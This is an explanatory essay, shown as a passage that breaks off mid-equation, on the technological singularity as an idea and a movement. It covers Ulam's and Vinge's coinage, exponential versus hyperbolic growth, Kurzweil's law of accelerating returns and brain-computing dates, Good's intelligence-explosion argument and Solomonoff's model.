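# The Singularity as a Cultural Movement: Accelerating Returns, the Omega Point and the Doubts of AI Researchers

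## What "the singularity" means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so largely driven by machines, that it transforms human affairs. Most versions of the prediction depend on artificial intelligence. Proponents expect that once machines can do all the intellectual work people can do (human-level AI), better machines will quickly follow and people will no longer control the pace of change. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the idea in the early 1980s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it, mainly through a 2005 book that predicted the singularity for 2045. The physicist Frank Tipler expressed a related hope in his cosmological theory of the Omega Point, a final state of the universe with unlimited computation. A movement with its own organisations and conferences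 grew up around these ideas. Critics compared it to a church, and many AI researchers were unconvinced.

People often mean different things by "the singularity". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, several of which can appear in the same author's work, and notes that some critics would rather drop the term. The word is confusing partly because it already had one meaning in mathematics and another in physics.

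### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The standard example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero from above and has no value at zero.

In physics, a singularity is a breakdown of spacetime, or at least of our theory of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes it as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. By one common definition, a spacetime is singular if it contains a path that cannot continue indefinitely. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, someone who falls into a simple black hole follows such a path. The path ends after a finite time on the faller's own watch, and the theory describes no later moment. The encyclopedia therefore warns against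 picturing a singularity as a thing with a location, since location presupposes the geometry that has failed.

The first person known to have applied the word "singularity" to human history was the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living in the ways familiar to us. Much later writing relies on this one sentence of the 49-page memoir, in which Ulam paraphrases the conversation without dating it or mentioning intelligent machines.

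"Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term, and both men knew it. Near such a point, a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, so it has no limit, not even infinity. One page later, Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is first defined. The method gives no value at an essential singularity. Ulam may have chosen the adjective with that in mind. If he did, the remark is about the failure of extrapolation and has little to do with infinite speed.

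Vinge took his image from physics. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes him in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, writing that when we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The physics is a little loose, because the event horizon, the boundary from within which no signal escapes, hides the inside of a black hole from an outside observer, and the singularity lies further in. But the image conveys Vinge's point that we cannot see past that transition.

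### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In a more literal reading, some measure of technology follows a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Whether a curve does this depends on its growth law.

Under exponential growth, a quantity x grows in proportion to its size:

dx/dt = kx, with the solution x = x₀e^(kt).

Here t is time, x₀ is the starting size and k is a constant. The quantity grows at a fixed percentage rate, so it doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every date.

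Under hyperbolic growth, the quantity grows in proportion to the square of its size:

dx/dt = kx².

Now the percentage rate is kx, which rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, and therefore

x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t).

As t approaches 1/(kx₀) the denominator shrinks to zero and x goes to infinity. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

If x₀ = 1 and k = 0.02 for both quantities, each begins by growing at 2 percent a year.

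| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 45 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.00 |
| 50 | 2.72 | no value |

The two columns are nearly the same for the first decade, and it would be hard to tell from rough data which law was at work. After that they diverge. The exponential quantity doubles about every 35 years and does not reach 50 until year 196. The hyperbolic one takes 25 years to double the first time, 12.5 the second, 6.25 the third and so on, so it doubles infinitely many times within 50 years. After year 50 the formula gives negative numbers, which means it no longer describes anything.

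The best-known hyperbola in this literature is the one that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted to nearly two thousand years of world population. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* explains that they used 24 estimates and that the best-fitting power of population was about 2, as in the law above. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* gives the fitted date of infinite population as 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. That date is now five weeks away, and the world population is a little over eight billion.

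Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer that could explain why population followed a square law. It assumes that technology improves in proportion both to the number of people and to the technology they already have, and that population expands to whatever number that technology can support at subsistence. Together, these assumptions make population grow at a rate proportional to its own square. The second assumption stopped holding as families had fewer children, and *singularity as phase transition* (2011) names falling fertility as the main reason the hyperbolic trend was breaking down long before the date it projected for the singularity.

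*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out a narrow zone between these two laws. In the general form dx/dt = kx^r, r = 1 gives an exponential and any r above 1 gives a finite-time singularity. If instead dx/dt = x log x, the quantity eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date, and its percentage growth rate grows exponentially. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns claims that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage builds the tools for the next. He words the fastest part of that law the same way, as exponential growth in the growth rate. On that wording, nothing in his picture becomes infinite in 2045 or any other year.

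Hardly anyone expects a real infinity. A mathematically trained contributor to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* disliked the word "singularity" for suggesting one, and remarked that even if the whole Earth turned into uranium-235, a simple exponential could still describe the explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anybody working in the field believes in a literal infinity, and Sandberg allows Tipler as a possible exception. The popular objection that nothing physical can become infinite therefore applies to almost none of the views it is aimed at. A hyperbola can fit a stretch of history well and then fail, just as an exponential fits only the start of an S-curve (growth that levels off at a limit). But without a real infinity, the date in the formula marks only the latest moment at which the trend can still hold. It doesn't predict what replaces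 the trend, which for population was a slowdown.

### Three claims under one name

The most useful classification of ideas about the singularity is Eliezer Yudkowsky's, from a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he helped found. He distinguishes three schools and gives each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. Sandberg lists nine meanings of the term, and their main groups are roughly the same three schools.

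One school holds that change keeps accelerating. Kurzweil is its chief advocate, and Yudkowsky also lists the futurist John Smart. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponentials, so closely that one can predict when inventions will arrive, including human-level AI. Advocates' favourite evidence is Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. Doubling every two years means growth of about 41 percent a year, or roughly a thousandfold in twenty years. Moore's law is a pattern observed in one industry, not a law of nature, and it can't be used to work out how many components a mind would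 need.

Vinge's school holds that the future can't be predicted beyond a certain point. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) calls the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded". In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said this was because the creative impetus would no longer come from us. We forecast society by forecasting what people will think of and do, so we couldn't forecast one in which somebody else did the thinking. His main evidence is the experience of science fiction writers like himself. He reports that those who tried to extrapolate seriously kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now it began within a lifetime or so. In 1983 he had joked that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world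 intelligible.

Yudkowsky states this school's strong claim as absolute unpredictability and illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. But a weak player who cannot guess a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will beat him, because he knows it is trying to win. How well we can predict a future with superhuman minds therefore depends on how much we could know about their aims and the physical limits they would work under. Novelists' difficulty in imagining that future is weak evidence about either.

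Vinge did not hold the absolute version, or at least not consistently. In the same 1993 essay, he discusses human extinction as one possible outcome and says that our best guesses about the later world will come from thinking about minds that differ from ours in more than speed. Some guesses can be better than others only if we can know something about that world. Sympathisers had not settled the question either. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated on the mailing list of the Extropians, an early group of technological optimists, whether people could understand "posthumans" at all, and Vinge took part.

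The remaining school expects runaway self-improvement in machines. Yudkowsky names himself and the statistician I. J. Good as its advocates. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits. This requires neither a smooth curve of progress nor any acceleration beforehand, so the machine that starts the process could appear even while technology is advancing slowly.

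Yudkowsky's main point is that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. He contradicts the unpredictability thesis, since he is predicting what superhuman minds will build. He also contradicts the runaway thesis, since those minds would not keep to a timetable set by human engineers. A forecaster who ends his curve when the machines arrive avoids both contradictions. The criticism seems fair when applied to Kurzweil, who expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and extends his curves through the sixteen years in between, when the machines that ought to disrupt them would already exist.

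### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea of intelligent machines arose separately from the word "singularity." In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed what people now call the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He meant it to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague to discuss. The test is an imperfect measure of human-level AI because it covers only conversation, and a program could pass a short version while being unable to do most jobs. Later forecasters have used it anyway because they can predict a date by which a machine will pass it.

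Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for what would follow once a machine could design machines better than people can. He thought such a machine was more likely than not to exist before the end of the twentieth century. He did not call this a singularity. Vinge applied Ulam's word to Good's idea. By his own account, he first said "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and the *Omni* piece followed a few months later. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* page calls that piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

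Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, added two ideas in *Mind Children* (1988). The first was a timetable based on hardware. He estimated the brain's computing power, extended the trend in computers, and concluded that machines would match that power by about 2010. The second was uploading, which means copying the working structure of a person's brain into a computer so that the copy carries on the person's mental life. Uploading raises the technical question of whether anyone could record a brain in enough detail for the copy to work, and the philosophical question of whether a working copy would be you or someone else who remembers being you. Because a person who could upload might outlive the body, some readers came to see the singularity as a matter of personal survival.

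Vinge describes a workshop held by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines in August 1992, where most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware to match the brain was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could mean that computers fell short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if this second group was right, the singularity might never come, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

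Vinge made his own forecast in the essay he presented in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The essay also quoted both Ulam and Good, which is largely how Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann in an obituary became a founding text. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technological progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity and believed that without it we would get only a glut of riches.

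Kurzweil came to the subject as an engineer who had built reading machines and music synthesisers. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) surveyed AI and forecast its progress. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) set out the law of accelerating returns for a general audience. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) adopted Vinge's term and gave the two dates now associated with it. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029, which he ties to a machine passing a demanding version of the Turing test, and the singularity itself in 2045, when he expects people to have merged with their machines. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

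## Kurzweil's argument from accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecast depends on two claims. He expects an ordinary computer to match the raw computing power of the human brain in the early 2020s. He also expects engineers to have learned enough from the brain by the end of that decade to write software that uses this power as well as people do. He brought the argument to a wide public in 1999 with *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a best-seller that revived a languishing debate over machine intelligence, according to the press profile *Kurzweil's law* (2001). He gave the equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and restated them more carefully in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book of that year.

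### Why technology should speed up

Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong by extending the recent pace of change in a straight line, an easy mistake because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He believes the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years. If so, the 21st century would bring nearly 15,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. His own figure is 20,000, presumably because he also expects the doubling time to shrink.

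Kurzweil argues that the speed-up comes from feedback, since each stage builds the tools for the next. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now design them on computers that work out many of the details. He applies the same reasoning to biology, where DNA provided a digital record for later evolution to build on. In his chronology, the first cells took billions of years to evolve, the big changes of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands. By the year 1000, a fundamental change of method took a century or two, and by 2000 it took a few years.

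People invest more in a technology as it becomes more useful, which strengthens the feedback. Kurzweil saw this at his own speech-recognition company. The previous version of a product would sell for perhaps a quarter of the price of the current one, and the company couldn't give away the version before that. The three main surviving competitors stayed very close to one another in quality, while firms that fell behind went out of business. Each company only had to sell something slightly cleverer than last year's product, without aiming at human-level AI. Kurzweil expects millions of such small steps, each with its own commercial reason, to add up to a machine that thinks.

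### Five technologies on one curve

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology can grow exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve and levels off as the method nears its limits. He argues that growth continues across successive technologies, because as one stalls, engineers and investors turn to another with higher limits.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from the 20th century, which shows how many instructions per second $1,000 in constant dollars would buy. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and found that the points curved upwards. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2000. The machines use five technologies: electromechanical calculators like those that processed the 1890 US census, relays, valves, separate transistors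 and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the integrated circuits. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said the Great Depression, two world wars and the Cold War had not visibly affected the curve.

Suppose each technology in the chain improves computing per dollar a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, before it stalls. If one technology takes thirty years to do this, computing per dollar doubles every three years on average. If the next takes only ten years, the average doubling time falls to one year. Computing per dollar then grows faster than exponentially across the chain, even though each technology eventually stalls.

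This only works if a new technology is ready each time an old one reaches its limits. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, when the features on a chip would be a few atoms wide, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to take over. He thought flat chips wasted the third dimension, which the brain uses. His favoured material was the carbon nanotube, and he calculated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a brain. He could point to four past transitions between technologies and several laboratory candidates for the fifth. That is decent evidence that engineers tend to find a successor, but it can't show that the next one will arrive on time, an objection that critics of the curves later raised.

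### The equations

Kurzweil's model has very few parts. V is the speed of computation, measured in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's accumulated knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to speed:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives

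dW/dt = c₁c₂W, with the solution W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t),

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. This is ordinary exponential growth. Speed is proportional to knowledge, so V grows in the same way and doubles every 0.69/(c₁c₂) years for as long as the constants hold.

But the historical doubling time was shrinking, and a plain exponential can't reproduce that. Kurzweil therefore adds N, the resources that people spend on computation, and assumes that N grows exponentially on its own account:

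N = c₃e^(c₄t)

Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to the total amount of computing, which is spending times speed per unit of cost:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)],

where W₀ is now just a constant that sets the scale. This is a double exponential, an exponential with another exponential in its exponent. The percentage growth rate, c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), itself grows at a fixed percentage rate. (The formula Kurzweil printed in 2001 has t² in the exponent once one multiplies it out, which is faster than exponential but slower than this. The 2005 appendix has the right form.)

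The feedback between computers and knowledge, which gives the law its name, produces only steady exponential growth here. All of the acceleration comes from N. If spending on computers stopped growing, c₄ would be zero and the doubling time would stop shrinking. The model assumes exponential growth in spending, based on the historical record, but doesn't explain it.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec instead let the number of computers grow with knowledge (W), as the power of each computer does. Total computing power is then proportional to W², and so is dW/dt. This gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Whether the model produces a steady exponential, a double exponential or a true mathematical singularity therefore depends on how many computers one assumes people will build.

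Kurzweil knew about the hyperbolic versions and worked through some of them in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. He calls his own assumption conservative because, in practice, improvements in circuits and algorithms multiply each other's effects rather than add to them, and an equation that fully reflected this would reach infinity in finite time. He rejects that result, arguing that matter and energy appear to be finite and that the data fit a double exponential. He also derives the double exponential without an assumption about spending. If knowledge works like a network whose value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size, its growth rate gains a term in W ln W, and the double exponential follows. He supports this premise only with a short analogy to the internet.

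### A brain for $1,000

To get a date out of the curve, Kurzweil needs to know how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he took 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and assumed that each connection performs 200 calculations per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

In 2005 he used the rounder figure of 10¹⁶, which he considered enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹. He justifies the lower figure partly by citing Lloyd Watts, who built a software model of a large part of the human auditory system. Kurzweil reports that such efficient simulations need about a thousand times less computation than the neurons they replace could theoretically perform.

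For the cost of computing he fitted a formula to the 20th-century data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y, then

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11.

For the year 2000 the exponent of 3.4 is 1, so the right-hand side is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, and S is about 2.5 billion. A brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ needs 8 million times as much, or 23 doublings. At one doubling a year, $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing in 2023.

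The yearly doubling is faster than Moore's law because Kurzweil counts the speed of transistors as well as their number. If a chip holds twice as many transistors every two years and they run twice as fast, its power quadruples in two years, or doubles every year. In his formula, the doubling time falls from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023. He uses the same curve for later milestones.

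| What the money buys | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's date |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2 × 10²¹ | 2037 |
| Ten billion human brains for $1,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2049 |
| Ten billion human brains for one cent | 2 × 10³¹ | 2059 |

Kurzweil has a good answer to the obvious objection that nobody knows how much computing a brain does. If computing power grows exponentially at a steep enough rate, even a huge underestimate of the brain delays his predicted date only modestly. An underestimate by a factor of a thousand would delay it by about nine years, a factor of a million by 17 years, and a factor of a billion by 24.

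The date is much more sensitive to the doubling time. With a doubling every two years, the same 23 doublings would last until 2046. The figures from 2000 onwards also assume a kind of calculation suited to simulating neural connections, which Kurzweil took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculation. By his estimate, that assumption made the date about six years earlier. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil gives a doubling time of about sixteen months and reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had when the 2005 book came out. Even at that rate, the date when $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain moves from 2023 to about 2031. One commentator, in *Halfway to the Singularity*, found from Kurzweil's own data that $1,000 bought a hundredth of the computing in 2023 that he had forecast.

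### Where the software comes from

Kurzweil acknowledges that a computer as powerful as a brain isn't necessarily intelligent. He calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient", because engineers also need what he terms the software of intelligence. He thinks the most promising way to get it is to copy the brain, a design that already works. Evolution took billions of years to produce the brain, but anyone with a good enough scanner can examine one.

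Kurzweil described several ways of scanning the brain. Researchers could freeze the brain of someone who has just died, cut it into very thin slices and record every neuron and connection. In 2001 Andreas Nowatzyk of Carnegie Mellon was planning to scan a mouse's nervous system this way, at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres. Living brains are harder to scan because a scanner outside the skull can't get close enough to capture the details. Kurzweil proposed scanning them with nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller. Billions of them would travel through the capillaries, scan the neurons from close up and send out the results by radio. He expected workable nanobots by about 2030, based on trends in the size and cost of machines.

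A scan alone provides only a large amount of data. Someone still has to work out what each region does and write a program that does the same. Watts's auditory model was Kurzweil's chief example of this step. It has five parallel pathways based on particular types of neuron, and it can locate and identify sounds in many of the ways human hearing does. Kurzweil expected similar models of all the other regions to follow, with understanding only slightly behind the scans, but he had just one good example to support this claim about the whole brain.

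Kurzweil separately argues from the genome that the task is manageable. A complete record of one adult brain, with every connection and the chemistry at each, would take thousands of trillions of bytes. But the human genome holds only about a billion bytes, and much of it is repetition. He puts the part that specifies the brain's initial design at roughly 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word in 2001. The adult brain therefore contains at least ten million times as much information as its design, and the difference must come from how the brain grows and what it learns. If that is right, engineers need to understand the patterns that recur throughout each region and the rules by which those patterns change with experience, rather than a hundred trillion connections one at a time.

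The genome limits how long a description of the brain's design can be, but not how long people will take to find and understand that description. Many short programs are hard to reconstruct from their behaviour, and the genome's instructions only work inside a living cell, which supplies a good deal that the genome doesn't specify. The argument therefore makes it plausible that people can understand the brain's design, but it gives much weaker support to any prediction of the decade in which they will.

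A machine built from the design alone would still have everything to learn, but Kurzweil points out that only one machine has to do the learning. His company spent years training a research computer on thousands of hours of recorded speech, and customers could then load the result in seconds. Electronic circuits were already ten million times faster than neurons, and computers don't forget. He concludes that a machine that reaches the human level will necessarily surpass it immediately, because it will combine human abilities with these advantages.

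Uploading requires more than the brain's general design, because the copy has to preserve a particular person's memories and character. Kurzweil expects it to become possible but leaves open the question of who the copy would be. If someone scanned and copied him in his sleep and then offered to destroy the original, he would object that he was still there. He notes that replacing his neurons a few at a time would end in the same situation as copying him and destroying the original, even though it seems harmless by comparison.

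### What 2029 and 2045 are supposed to bring

Kurzweil traces his 2029 prediction, that a machine will pass a valid Turing test, to the 1999 book. He thinks passing requires human-level command of language and common sense. Turing left the details of the test open, so Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed on much stricter rules than usual for their bet on the question. A machine that passed would have to hide some of its abilities, because a contestant who could solve any mathematical problem at once would obviously not be human. Kurzweil therefore expects that a machine that passes will already be far better than the best people in most fields. He has since made a medical prediction for the same year. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him telling an audience in 2024 that, after 2029, people who look after themselves will gain more than a year of life expectancy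 for every year they live.

Kurzweil places the singularity itself later and ties it to an amount of computing. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he predicts that by the mid-2040s the computing capacity people produce each year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The appendix to the 2005 book has the figures needed to reconstruct the billion. Ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each perform 10²⁶ calculations per second in total. The world already spent roughly a trillion dollars a year on computation in 2005, and once $1,000 buys the capacity of all those brains, a trillion dollars will buy a billion times as much. The appendix puts the $1,000 milestone at about 2049, roughly four years later than the 2045 date for the singularity, which is a small gap for a forecast of this kind.

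More importantly, no test determines when the singularity has happened. AI Impacts reports that Kurzweil considered the early 2030s but decided that the expansion of intelligence by then would not be profound enough to count, whereas a billionfold expansion would be. Someone who considered a thousandfold expansion profound enough could use the same curve and get an earlier date.

By 2024 Kurzweil was describing 2045 in more personal terms. He predicts that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in higher thought, to computers in the cloud. The artificial part of a person's mind, he says, will soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and millions of times by 2045. Because he expects people to merge with machines in this way, he doesn't see AI as a rival. He calls "singularity" a metaphor for a change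 that we can't understand at our present level of intelligence, but he expects people to become intelligent enough as it happens to keep up with it.

He places this in a history of six epochs, each using the information processing of the one before. Physics and chemistry came first, followed by life, brains and technology. The fifth epoch is the merger of minds with machines. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into computers. In 2001 Kurzweil thought it would spread at close to the speed of light, and he took the lack of detected signals from other civilisations as evidence that none had reached this stage before us.

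### The talk to the AAAI Fellows

On 15 July 2006 Kurzweil presented his argument to the Fellows of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, senior researchers honoured for their work. In the title of his talk, he promised a machine that could pass the Turing test within a quarter of a century. *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (Chao and Aggarwal, 2006) contains notes on the talk.

Kurzweil began by conceding that children still outdid machines, and recalled a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that nobody could yet tell a machine how to tie shoelaces. He then said that the power of information technology was doubling every year, as was the spatial resolution of brain modelling. Assuming that the pace of progress doubles every decade, he told the Fellows to expect it to reach 32 times the present pace after fifty years, or five doublings. To explain how anyone could forecast inventions,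 he compared them to particles and molecules, which move unpredictably one by one but predictably in bulk.

Much of the talk dealt with practical AI. In 1988 a Carnegie Mellon chess computer had played at a rating of about 2400, against 2800 for the best humans, and Deep Blue had done better with more computing power and better pattern recognition. Kurzweil demonstrated a hand-held reading machine for the blind that photographed a book page and interpreted the image. He said that there had been very few uses of AI fifteen years earlier, and that the economy now depended on it.

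Kurzweil's example from the brain was the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement and has a highly repetitive structure. Researchers had simulated more than 10,000 of its neurons and 300,000 of its connections, including all the principal cell types. The human brain has about 100 billion neurons, so the simulation was tiny by comparison. Kurzweil offered the cerebellum as a sign that a brain region can be very large and still have a simple design. He added that models often get simpler at a higher level of description.

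Kurzweil also anticipated objections. He answered people who were merely incredulous by pointing to the trends. Others would say that exponential growth always ends, as it did for the rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food. Kurzweil agreed that limits exist but called them "not very limiting". He had written in his 2001 essay that computing would not approach the physical limits of matter and energy in this century. He accepted that one must check whether a successor to the flat chip is viable, and said that molecular computing was already working.

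Another objection was that AI had developed in the opposite order to a person. Machines could do some things that are hard for adults, yet they had trouble telling a dog from a cat. Kurzweil replied that pattern recognition was improving rapidly. He answered the objection that the brain was too complicated with the genome argument, this time putting the compressed code at 30 to 100 million bytes.

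Kurzweil also considered the physicist Roger Penrose's suggestion that tiny tubules inside neurons perform quantum computing. He saw no evidence for it and argued that human thinking shows no sign of the abilities a quantum computer would have. Even if Penrose were right, he argued, that would only prove that quantum computing is feasible, so engineers could build quantum computers too. He also argued that banning the technology because of its dangers would drive the work underground and leave responsible scientists without the tools to defend against those dangers.

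Kurzweil knew he was more optimistic than his colleagues. In Wired's *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, he recalled that the consensus at AI@50, a Dartmouth conference that same year, was that the goal was 50 years away, while he was saying 23.

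## Machines that design better machines

Kurzweil's forecast depends on historical trends continuing for decades. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts with one very capable machine and concerns only what that machine could do next, so it does not rely on any trend.

### Good's argument and Vinge's four routes

An early version of the idea appears in Good's 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. Once people had a good enough machine, he wrote, they could use it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the outcome could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes his guess, from the same report, that the first really useful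 artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means it would arrive between 1972 and 1989.

The famous version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
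3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The third step nearly follows from the first two, but Good's definition compares the machine with individual people, and no one designs a computer alone. A machine could outdo any single engineer and still make slower progress than the thousands of engineers who built it. Good could answer that people would build many copies, but then the argument depends on how much the copies cost.

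The bigger gap is between the third step and the fourth, because endless improvements need not add up to an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50 percent better, which designs one 25 percent better, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it could, yet none is more than 2.4 times as good as the first. An explosion also requires the improvements to stay large and keep coming quickly. Good gives no argument for this in the famous passage, where he says only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

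In 1993, Vinge adopted Good's conclusion but allowed for more ways to start, describing four routes to superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhuman themselves. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing, since it starts with something that already works.

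Vinge's dates, within thirty years and not after 2030, apply to all four routes to superhuman intelligence, not just to Good's machine. A drug that made people far cleverer by 2030 would fulfil his prediction even if no machine had designed a better one, although he expected cleverer people to speed up progress in much the same way.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, seems to have been the first person to turn Good's idea into a calculation with dates. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) set out seven milestones, the first of which had already been reached.

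| Milestone | What it is | Solomonoff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth meeting that began modern AI research | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including learning and forming new concepts | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | 5 to 10 years after B |
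| E | A machine with problem-solving ability near a person's in the fields it is built for | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | From the calculation below |

Researchers had pursued Milestone C before. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several fields but couldn't devise good rules of thumb for itself.

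Solomonoff distinguished a machine that matches one person (E) from one that matches the whole computer science community (F). He estimated that at most several thousand creative people were behind the progress of computer science, and supposed that ten thousand copies of a human-level machine would match them. The copies need little training, because one machine can pass its memory to the next.

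His calculation uses two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

According to the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy new members. According to the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff took the price of computing to halve every four years with people alone, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Combining the equations gives

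dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

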